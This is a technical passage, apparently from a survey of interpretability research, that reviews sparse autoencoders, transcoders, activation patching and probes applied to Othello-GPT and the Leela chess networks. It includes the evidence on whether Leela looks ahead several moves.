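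An early 2024 attempt to find these states with an autoencoder had little success. The autoencoder had 1,024 features and was trained on an Othello network that predicted illegal moves about 5 per cent of the time. A square's state counted as found if a single feature could identify the positions containing it with an AUROC above 0.9. Linear probes reached this threshold for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state, but the autoencoder's features reached it for only nine, all of them empty squares. Later changes to the autoencoder and the choice of layer raised the count to 33, the figure that *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* cites.

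The test required one feature for each square, which the sparsity penalty does little to encourage. One of the autoencoder's features seemed to respond when five neighbouring squares in a line all held white discs. A person can easily name that pattern, but the feature fails the test. The low score therefore shows that the autoencoder did not learn a separate feature for each square, though its features may still represent the board.

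### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues wrote programs to compute about 1,000 yes-or-no properties of a position. Most concern whether a particular piece is on a particular square. The rest are strategic properties in chess, such as whether a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing its king). They designed one score that requires a separate feature for each property and another that allows combinations of features.

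Both scores use precision and recall. A feature's precision is the share of its activations in which the property is present, and its recall is the share of positions with the property in which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 positions in a test set have a knight on f3, and three features respond to it.

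| Feature | Active in | Of these, with a knight on f3 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 positions | 40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| B | 50 other positions | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C | 200 positions | 90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Coverage is the score of the best single feature for each property, averaged over all properties. For a knight on f3, the best feature is B, which scores 0.67. Board reconstruction uses every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 and predicts a knight on f3 whenever any of them is active. Here it would use A and B but not C, find 90 of the 100 knights with no false alarms, and score 0.95. The published version scores all the pieces on a board together and averages over positions. Karvonen and colleagues chose the high-precision features using 1,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

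The scores exclude empty squares and chess pieces that had not left their starting squares. Otherwise, an autoencoder could score well just by detecting how far the game had gone. An autoencoder trained on the first layer of the chess network, where probes find very little information about the board, scored 0.01 on reconstruction with these squares excluded and 0.52 with them included.

| Score at layer 6 | Autoencoder, random network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe, trained network |
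|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction largely explains the early failure. Few features match a single square, but the precise ones together recover most of the board. The chess figures are less certain than they look, because an appendix to the same paper gives different values, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

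Autoencoders still do worse than probes, which suggests that they miss some of what the network represents. The comparison favours the probes, though, since only they are trained on the correct answers. It is also unclear what coverage a perfect autoencoder would have. If the network uses combinations of pieces, an accurate list of its features should have coverage well below 1.

The comparison with a random network matters even more for strategic properties. The table gives F1 scores for the probe and the best reconstruction scores for the autoencoders.

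| Property of a chess position | Probe, trained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Autoencoder, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A pawn can capture *en passant* | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The player still has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
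| The player attacks two major pieces at once (a fork) | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The high score for queens provides almost no evidence about what the network learned, because the random network scores nearly as well. Queens tend to leave the board as the game goes on, so the number of moves played is a good clue to whether they remain. *En passant*, a special pawn capture that is legal only immediately after certain pawn moves, provides much better evidence. It is rare, the random network's features do not detect it, and the autoencoder found it without labels.

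The failures on pins and forks have two possible explanations. The autoencoder may have missed these patterns, or the network may not represent them in a form that a linear method can detect. The probes' mediocre scores make the second explanation plausible.

Neither score measures whether the network uses the features. In Davis and colleagues' chess edits, autoencoder features worked much worse than probe directions. An autoencoder may therefore detect a piece reliably without providing a good direction for changing it.

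### A different sparsity penalty

Karvonen and colleagues also used their scores to test a change in training. The usual penalty grows with the strength of an activation, so training makes activations smaller than they should be, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose that only one feature is active and that its correct activation is *a*. The activation *f* that minimises (*a* − *f*)² + *λf* is then *a* − *λ*/2 when *a* is large enough.

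Ideally, the penalty would count the active features and ignore how strong they are, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Karvonen and colleagues approach it gradually with a method they call *p*-annealing, which replaces the penalty with

*λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢᵖ

The method starts with *p* = 1, the ordinary penalty, and lowers *p* to 0.2 during training. At *p* = 1, the penalty for an activation of 4 is 40 times the penalty for one of 0.1. At *p* = 0.2, the penalties are about 1.32 and 0.63, so shrinking the strong activation reduces the total penalty only a little, while switching off the weak one reduces it a lot. Training that starts with a low *p* tends to get stuck in a poor solution. The method also has to keep adjusting *λ*, because changing *p* changes the size of the penalty.

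Autoencoders trained this way consistently had better coverage than ordinary ones. They did about as well as gated autoencoders, an existing design that computes separately which features are active and how strongly, but gated autoencoders need 50 per cent more computation. Autoencoders with 8,192 features also had better game scores than those with 4,096, a difference that the usual indirect measures did not show. This supports using board games to compare training methods, although nobody knows whether the method that does best on chess will also do best on text.

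### Following features through Othello-GPT

Listing a layer's features doesn't explain how the network computes them. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced the connections in a small Othello network with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. They trained an autoencoder on the output of every attention layer and every MLP. Since the residual stream is the sum of these outputs, they could describe any later layer's input as a sum of earlier features.

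For an attention head, this makes it possible to divide up the credit exactly, apart from reconstruction errors and a step that rescales the stream. Hold the head's attention weights fixed. A feature with activation *c* and direction **d** at an earlier move *j* then contributes

*A*ᵢⱼ × *c* × (**e** · *W***d**)

to a later feature at move *i*. Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention from *i* to *j*, *W* combines the head's two weight matrices, and **e** is the later feature's row in its encoder. An MLP is not linear, so He and colleagues hold part of each neuron's response fixed and treat the rest as a sum. They compared this approximation with patching on 180 features. On average, the two methods' lists of the five most important inputs had an overlap of 0.68, measured as shared inputs divided by all inputs on either list.

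In one game, three successive moves placed white, black and white discs on adjacent squares of a diagonal, and the last move flipped the black disc. Three features from the first attention layer represented who had played on each square, and the MLP in the second layer combined them into a feature for the flipped disc. This step depends on all three discs, as the flanking rule requires.

The next attention layer assembled a larger part of the board. One head copied what the network had computed at the same player's previous move, where "mine" already meant the right colour. Another read from the opponent's move and swapped "mine" and "yours". This agrees well with Maar's account, in which attention heads carry colours from one move to later ones.

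He and colleagues report finding every type of feature that earlier probing studies had identified, though not necessarily a feature for every square. They acknowledge that they present only representative cases with clean structure. In the example above, the three largest contributions made up only a small part of the final feature's activation, although most of the others had similar meanings. About 1,000 features are active at each position, so a complete account of even this small network would be very long.

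*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) measured how many features in a six-by-six Othello network have a simple description. Zhang trained transcoders as well as autoencoders. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an autoencoder, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore describe steps in the computation and not just the contents of a layer. The network's predictions stayed almost as accurate when transcoders replaced its MLPs.

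Zhang then used decision trees to predict when each feature was active from yes-or-no facts about the game. In the first layer, the predictions were almost perfect for 58.1 per cent of the transcoder features, with an F1 score above 0.99. In the last layer, this was true of only 1.8 per cent. Larger combinations of trees seldom helped. For 13 to 20 per cent of the features, Zhang concludes that the list of facts did not include what the feature responds to. An autoencoder can be trained without labels, but naming its features still requires a set of concepts, which can be incomplete.

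*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reports a similar change with depth in Othello-GPT, from fixed attributes such as the edges of the board to discs that change during play. It favours autoencoders over linear probes for finding features made of several parts. Probes scored better in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, but the findings are compatible because a probe will usually read a known label more accurately, while an autoencoder can find a combination that nobody had labelled. Cao and colleagues used such features to look for signs of illegal moves.

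### Contrasting lines of play in Leela

The first attempt on Leela combined autoencoders with Schut and colleagues' comparison of better and worse lines. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, studied a convolutional version of the network. Each input joins the activations for a starting position to those for a later position, taken from either the better line or a worse one. Poupart divides the features into a common set *c* and a distinguishing set *d*, and adds this to the loss:

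‖**c**⁺ − **c**⁻‖₁ + ‖**d**⁺ ⊙ **d**⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the two lines, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The first term pushes the common features to have the same activations in both lines. The second term penalises any distinguishing feature that is active in both lines. If this works, the *d* features should contain what makes one plan better than the other.

There is little evidence that the *d* features capture the difference between better and worse lines. A linear probe trained to distinguish the two had an F1 score of 0.566 with the *d* features and 0.537 with the *c* features, which were supposed to leave that difference out. Both scores are close to the 0.5 that guessing would give if the two kinds of line were equally common. Poupart also describes a feature related to protecting pieces and another related to threats by rooks, but picked them by hand from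 their strongest examples. They may well be meaningful chess features, but they are weak evidence that the method isolated plans.

### Replacing Leela's layers

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied transcoders to BT4, a much stronger Leela network. BT4 has 15 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and 1,024 numbers per square. Without search, it solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one and 70.7 per cent of mate-in-five puzzles.

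On each square, their transcoders' encoder keeps the 30 largest of 16,384 feature activations and sets the others to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Zhang avoided this rule because it forces easy positions to use as many features as hard ones, which made the features harder to interpret in early experiments.

Transcoders cannot describe how information moves between squares, so Lin and colleagues also replaced the attention layers. Each feature in the replacement is a very small attention head that reads one number from every square and writes along one fixed direction. Its activation on square *i* is

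*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ (**w** · **x**ⱼ)

where **x**ⱼ holds the activations for square *j*, **w** selects what the feature reads there, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention that square *i* pays to square *j*. Each term in the sum shows how much one square contributed. If a feature is active on h7 and nearly all of its activation comes from a bishop on d3, for example, it may represent the bishop's control of h7. These layers also have 16,384 features, with 30 active on each square.

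To check their interpretations, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of about 20 features and measured how well the rule predicted where the feature was active. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Interpretation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Square with an opposing knight | 100 | 100 |
| Opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| Square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7 | 85.8 |
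| Square that an opposing rook covers along its rank | 99.3 | 23.8 |
| Square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| Loss of a rook or queen forced by a check | 71.5 | 11.6 |

A precision of 67 per cent may still be impressive for a rare pattern, since a feature active at random would almost never coincide with a mating threat. Lin and colleagues suggest that recall is only 10 per cent because the autoencoder has split one concept into several narrower features, each covering some of the cases. But the feature could also represent something more specific that the researchers had not recognised, which would produce the same numbers. To distinguish between these explanations, they would have to find the other features and show that together they cover the missing cases.

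Three chess players also rated features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations seemed, without knowing which kind they were rating. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's own MLP neurons, so the sparse features are easier for people to recognise. But consistent activations don't establish that a particular interpretation is right, and the features with rules are only about 20 out of almost half a million.

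### A missed mate in one

To find which features matter for a move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature from the residual stream and record how the move's probability changes. They remove features by steering, the same kind of vector addition that Nanda and colleagues used to edit Othello-GPT. The added vector is *α* times the feature's current contribution, so setting *α* to −1 cancels it. In their main example, they keep the 200 features with the largest effects and link two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than a tenth of its activation. They call the resulting network of features a reasoning pathway.

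In that example, White can mate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects the queen there. BT4 gives this move only 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 per cent for a queen capture on d7. Lin and colleagues changed the activations in several ways to find out why.

| Change | Probability of the mating move (per cent) |
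|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| Block what three bishop features carry from d3 to h7 | 23.4 |
| Subtract twice the contribution of the bishop features (*α* = −2) | 0.7 |
| Copy a rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3 |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6 |
| Remove the actual pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7 |

The rook result is the easiest to interpret. Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending h7, so the coverage feature is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying it to h7 makes the network treat the pawn there as defended. The mating move's probability falls by two thirds, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 switch off or weaken. The network therefore uses this feature roughly as its name suggests.

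The evidence about the bishop is weaker. Blocking its three features lowers the probability by only about five percentage points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to backup features in other layers, and the three features they found do write in very similar directions. The drop to 0.7 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because *α* = −2 reverses the contribution instead of removing it, and could push the activations into a state that no real position produces.

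Surprisingly, an unrelated pawn on g2 stops the network from choosing the mate. Removing the feature for this pawn has almost the same effect as removing the pawn, which is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overvalues defence. With the pawn in place, the network rates White's position as safe and becomes less sensitive to an immediate win.

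The moves' raw scores support part of this explanation. Removing the pawn feature raises the mating move's score from 2.04 to 3.53, but it lowers the scores of the two rival moves much more, from 2.26 to −0.79 and from 1.95 to −2.24. If only the rivals' scores had changed, the mating move's probability would still have reached about 72 per cent, so the pawn feature's main effect was to raise the scores of the alternatives. The finer steps of the explanation have less support. Lin and colleagues steered a later feature for queen exchanges, which they think passes on the pawn's effect, and the mating move's probability rose by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 when the pawn feature was removed.

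BT4 solves nearly every mate in one, so its failure in this position is unusual, and the causes may not explain its ordinary moves. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the pathways of the two most probable moves across many positions. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move and found an average overlap of 7.1 per cent. The overlap was 1.6 per cent when one move was much more probable than the other and 13.7 per cent when both moves started from the same square. They conclude that the network evaluates different moves in parallel. The low overlap is partly due to the network's design, because the output stage reads only the two squares involved in each move.

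The pathways also leave out whatever the replacement layers fail to reproduce. In every layer, the replacements explain more than 60 per cent of the variance in the original output, but the fit is poorer for attention in the middle layers, where much of the information moves between squares. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that many features remain hard to interpret. They tried using language models to name the features, but the answers were unreliable even when the models received the board and the active squares.

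## Testing Leela Chess Zero for look-ahead

Most of the features that Lin and colleagues interpreted in BT4 describe the current position, such as which squares a bishop can reach. A strong player also considers positions that have not arisen yet. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela looks ahead like this in a single pass. In the puzzle from the first section, White moves the knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and the rook moves to h4 with checkmate. Leela finds the knight move. It might do so because it computes the rook's later move to h4, or because it has learned that knight checks on g6 often win in similar positions.

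Jenner explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2024, *38.3*) that look-ahead in this sense requires the network to represent specific moves it is likely to make later and to use them to choose its current move.

### Where Leela could store a future move

Leela has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the small version of the language model GPT-2. Its output stage scores a move using the vectors of two squares, the one where the piece starts and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers treat future moves the same way. If so, information about the rook's move should be in the vector for d4, where the rook starts, or the vector for h4, where it lands. There is no such obvious place to look in Othello-GPT, because each of its vectors belongs to a move that a player has already made.

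Leela's input labels each piece as the player's or the opponent's. For each square, it also lists the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, but it contains no future moves.

### Choosing the puzzles and the altered positions

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning line of at least three moves. Many were easy enough to solve by rules of thumb, so they used a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters to filter them. A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

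- The weak network gives each of the player's moves in the winning line a probability of at most 10 per cent.
- Leela gives each of these moves at least 50 per cent when it receives the position in which the move is due.
- The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent.

The first condition removes puzzles that can be solved by recognizing simple patterns. The second removes puzzles that Leela gets wrong, because researchers would not know which line to search for in them. The third makes the opponent's reply obvious, so researchers have only one third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles met all three conditions.

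Activation patching also requires an altered copy of each position. If the copy differed in many ways, nearly every part of the network would seem important. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred small changes for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the changes that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move below 10 per cent but barely reduced the weak network's preference for it. From these they chose the one that affected the weak network's move probabilities least.

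In the example, the change is on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8, so a piece there would block the mate. The knight check still looks natural, but it no longer wins. If the network relies on the general appearance of the position, its output should hardly change. If it takes the rook's move into account, it should no longer choose the knight check.

### Patching one square at a time

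Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered position into the original one, a single square and layer at a time, and measured the fall in the winning move's log odds:

log odds = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the move's probability. The same fall in log odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. The table converts the three falls that matter below into percentages.

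| Original probability | After a fall of 0.55 | After a fall of 1.5 | After a fall of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 18 | 13 |
| 75 | 63 | 40 | 31 |
| 90 | 84 | 67 | 58 |

In the example, the most important square changes with depth, from h6 in an early layer to h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The importance of h6 is expected because the two inputs differ only there, so every later difference has to start on that square. The importance of g6 is also expected because the output stage computes the knight move's score partly from it. But nothing in the network's design makes h4 important, and no piece moves there until the third move.

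The same pattern holds on average across the whole set. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the winning move by 1.88. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the roughly 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima average only 0.55, even though each is the largest of many effects and the third move's target was chosen in advance. The results were similar when they measured the effect on Leela's estimate of its chance of winning instead of on the move.

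The effect varies considerably between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that some show no effect, even after the filtering, while in others a small intervention lowers the probability the network gives the winning move from 50 or 60 per cent to about 10. He could explain many of the failures by looking at them individually, but he acknowledged that his explanations might not convince anyone else.

### A head that connects the third move to the first

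If h4 holds information about the rook's move, some part of the network must carry it to g6, where the output stage can use it. To find that part, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other head.

Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest weight in this head is the one that connects the first move's target square to the third move's target square. In the example, that is the weight for g6 attending to h4.

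Jenner and colleagues then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The effect of the single weight is remarkable because Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights in a pass. The head's place in the network also fits the patching results, in which the most important square is the third move's around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's after layer 12.

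Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. The head can't be the only route, since the single weight has a smaller effect than this in most puzzles. It is also unclear how the head selects the right square. Part of each attention weight in Leela comes from an additional small network that reads the whole board, which Jenner and colleagues did not analyse.

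### Heads that follow piece movements

To evaluate the rook's move to h4, a network also has to compute how a rook could move from there. Many of Leela's attention heads seem suited to this. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention weights and found 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. They suspect that Leela handles queens mainly by combining bishop and rook heads.

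They tested these heads by blocking other squares from reading the third move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. In the example, this means cutting off h4 in the rook heads. They kept only the connection between h4 and the rook's starting square, d4, so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences, such as the attack on the king.

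The example only illustrates the method, because its line ends with the third move. The actual test used puzzles with longer lines, which leave something to work out after the third move. In 60 per cent of these, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting off the same square in the heads for other pieces, or cutting off a random square, had little effect.

This result adds to what the patching shows. No rook stands on h4 in the position Leela receives, so if cutting off h4 hurts in the rook heads but not in the knight or bishop heads, the network is treating h4 as a square from which a rook will act. These heads probably also have many simpler uses, such as finding what the rooks already on the board attack.

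### A probe for the third move

The third line of evidence is a probe that predicts the third move directly. Its form comes from L12H12, which computes part of its attention weights by comparing two squares. For each square *y*, the probe computes

score(*y*) = (*U***h**_y)ᵀ (*V***h**₁)

where **h**_y holds the 768 activations for square *y* and **h**₁ those for the first move's target square, which is g6 in the example. The learned tables *U* and *V* reduce each set of activations to 32 numbers, and the score is high when the two short lists match. The probe then applies a softmax over all 64 squares. It is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two sets of activations when the other stays fixed. A second probe of the same form then starts from the predicted target square and predicts where the piece comes from.

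Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights. They describe the probes as predicting the third move, but the accuracy they plot is only for that move's target square.

The control shows that the probe does not work out the answer itself from the input, but it leaves the same doubt as the random-network comparison in Othello. Training may have produced something that helps find h4, such as a mark for squares from which a rook could attack the king, without the network representing the rook's move there as a future event. Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret.

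The team also failed to use the probe for the kind of edit that worked in Othello-GPT. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made Leela play badly, but so did random changes. They had no result showing that adding a different future move made Leela switch to the first move that would prepare for it. The causal evidence therefore shows only that Leela fails when it loses certain information, which is weaker than showing that it acts correctly on information researchers have inserted.

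### Selected puzzles and sacrifices

The 22,500 puzzles are only 2.5 per cent of the original set, and puzzles are unusual positions. Jenner and colleagues reply that they never claimed that Leela looks ahead in every position, which people don't do either. An average over all positions could hide a mechanism that Leela uses only in positions that require it. The filters also depend on the networks' output, not on their activations, so they don't guarantee that h4 will turn out to be important.

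The size of the effects depends on which puzzles are selected. Jenner and colleagues say they did not tune the thresholds on interpretability results, but in the post announcing the paper they report that ordinary tactics puzzles had given noisy results and often small effects, which became clearer once they removed the puzzles that the weak network could solve. They add that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. The figures of 1.88 and 92 per cent therefore describe the positions that show look-ahead best. Sandmann and colleagues later found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects, on puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

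The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the filtered puzzles, the first two moves have the same target square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as the pawn does on g6. The figure in the original set is 47 per cent. The results might therefore be evidence about sacrifices and not about look-ahead in general.

Jenner and colleagues checked by analysing the two groups separately. When the first two target squares differ, the effects are generally much weaker, though most follow the same pattern. The exception is L12H12. Removing its other 4,095 weights in these puzzles does more damage than removing the one that connects the third move to the first, so the head may be doing something else there. They also considered whether the head instead connects the third move to the second, which would look the same when the first two targets coincide.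 Cutting that connection in puzzles where the targets differ had even less effect. The evidence from patching and probing therefore extends beyond sacrifices, but the evidence from L12H12 mostly does not.

### The opponent's missing reply

Patching the second move's target square has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where that square differs from the first move's target. If Leela worked through the moves in order, one would expect the second move to matter too, since a player calculating this line has to consider the pawn's capture on g6 before the rook's move to h4.

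Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons why it might not. The opponent's reply is obvious by design in these puzzles, so the network may need little computation to find it. Patching can also only detect information whose loss makes the winning move less attractive, and losing the reply may not do that. If Leela's computation left out the capture on g6, White would appear to keep the knight, and the check would look at least as good as before.

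Probes give this explanation some support. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network. The probes found the target squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching those squares had no significant direct effect. Leela therefore seems to hold information about the replies without depending on it in the same way. The result for the second move is weaker evidence, because probes on a random network also did noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones. The fourth move was harder to predict than the fifth, which is odd if the network uses the fourth move to work out the fifth.

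### Longer lines

Cruz separates puzzles by their target squares, numbering each new square in order of appearance. The example is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves go to g6 and the third goes to h4. A puzzle whose three moves all go to different squares is a 123 puzzle.

Cruz used Jenner and colleagues' set for lines of five moves and collected about 2,200 further puzzles, with looser filters, for lines of seven. In most of the five-move groups, patching the fifth move's target square lowers the odds of the correct first move. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect that varies between groups, and a probe for that square does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead. This count includes the current move, so the seventh move comes six turns later. The evidence suggests that this is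 close to the limit of how far the network can look ahead.

The effects depend strongly on how each move relates to the one before it. In the table, letters stand for the target squares of three successive moves, by the player, the opponent and the player again.

| Target squares | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | strongest |
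| A, B, C | all three moves go to different squares | intermediate |
| A, C, C | the player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | weakest |

This order holds for the third and fifth moves. For example, patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect in a 11223 puzzle, where the player gives up two pieces in a row, but hardly any in a 11233 puzzle, where the fifth move recaptures. The order holds only partly for the seventh move. Cruz takes the regularity as a sign that Leela uses similar mechanisms at different distances instead of a separate rule for each future move.

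L12H12 broadly fits this account. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. But it matters much more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more active in lines that don't. In three-move puzzles of types 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect. Some groups also break the pattern Cruz proposes for L12H12. If Leela has a general procedure for looking ahead, different parts of the network seem to carry it out in different kinds of position.

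### Comparing lines of play

Jenner and colleagues call their finding look-ahead rather than search because they tested only one line in each puzzle. Search requires comparing the consequences of at least two moves. A network might instead follow a single promising line and, if it turned out badly, choose a safe move without examining where that leads.

Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Each move had to have a clear continuation, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to go to four different squares. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met these conditions. He altered each position in a way that spoiled both lines, then patched one square at a time.

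When Cruz patched the third move's square in one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is what one would expect if Leela had looked ahead along both lines, but it is less clear that Leela compares them. Move probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the other. Leela could score each move separately, partly by what follows it, and the output stage would produce this effect. Scoring moves this way would still be a shallow form of search, and it agrees with the evidence from BT4 that different moves depend on largely separate features. The effects are small, however, and the groups Cruz reports contain between 36 and 111 puzzles.

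An unpublished trial that Jenner described to Filan avoided the problem with move probabilities by using Leela's estimate of its winning chances. In a few positions, either of two first moves would start a mating sequence. Interfering with only one of them left the estimate high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. Leela seemed to treat the position as won if either move worked. The evidence is anecdotal because the team had no reliable way to find many such positions.

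### Multi-move patterns

The most serious objection is consistent with all the measurements. A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that Leela might recognise a pattern that covers several moves instead of looking ahead. It could learn that a knight check on g6 tends to win when the king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn when the check fails, for example because a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate.

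Such a network would also need information from h4, so patching that square would make it miss the winning move too. A probe could learn to find h4 from the same information. On this view, any network that solves these puzzles has to detect whether the rook can give mate on h4, and the experiments can't show how it does so. The commenter's test for real look-ahead is whether the network can handle a combination it has never seen. A network that follows the moves would find the bishop's block on h6 even if no training game contained that defence, while one that had memorised the pattern would miss it.

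Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between memorising patterns and look-ahead. A network could learn increasingly general patterns: one for these exact squares, one for any rook mate along the h-file, one for rook mates anywhere, or one for any attack that a piece might block. A procedure that covered every case would amount to look-ahead. He places Leela somewhere in the middle. He thinks the attention heads are the best evidence that it is not at the memorising end, because the same heads do the same job across a wide range of positions.

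That is a fair reply to the claim that Leela has only a list of separate patterns. L12H12 connects the first and third moves wherever they are on the board, and Cruz's results suggest that it does something similar for later moves. But this doesn't show that Leela can work out an unfamiliar combination, and the strong dependence on captures and checkmates is what we would expect from a network with many specialised mechanisms. Cruz acknowledges that he cannot tell whether he has found true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

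Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "look-ahead". By Jenner's definition, a network that represents the rook's move to h4 and uses it to choose the knight move looks ahead, however it learned to do so. The commenter reserves the term for a procedure that goes through the moves and assesses the position they lead to. The experiments give good evidence that Leela looks ahead in Jenner's sense in difficult tactical positions, but they don't show, even in outline, what algorithm it uses. Leela might start from the mate on h4 and look for a move that prepares it, or start from the knight move and work out what could follow. Both would produce the same experimental results.

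One way to make progress would be to run the commenter's proposed experiment, which trains a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, but removes all examples of one mating pattern from the second task. A network that follows its own predicted moves to the end should still detect the mate. Jenner expected a narrow pattern to carry over anyway, because both tasks would share most of the network, but was unsure about a broad one, such as every back-rank mate. Testing a broad pattern would therefore be more informative.
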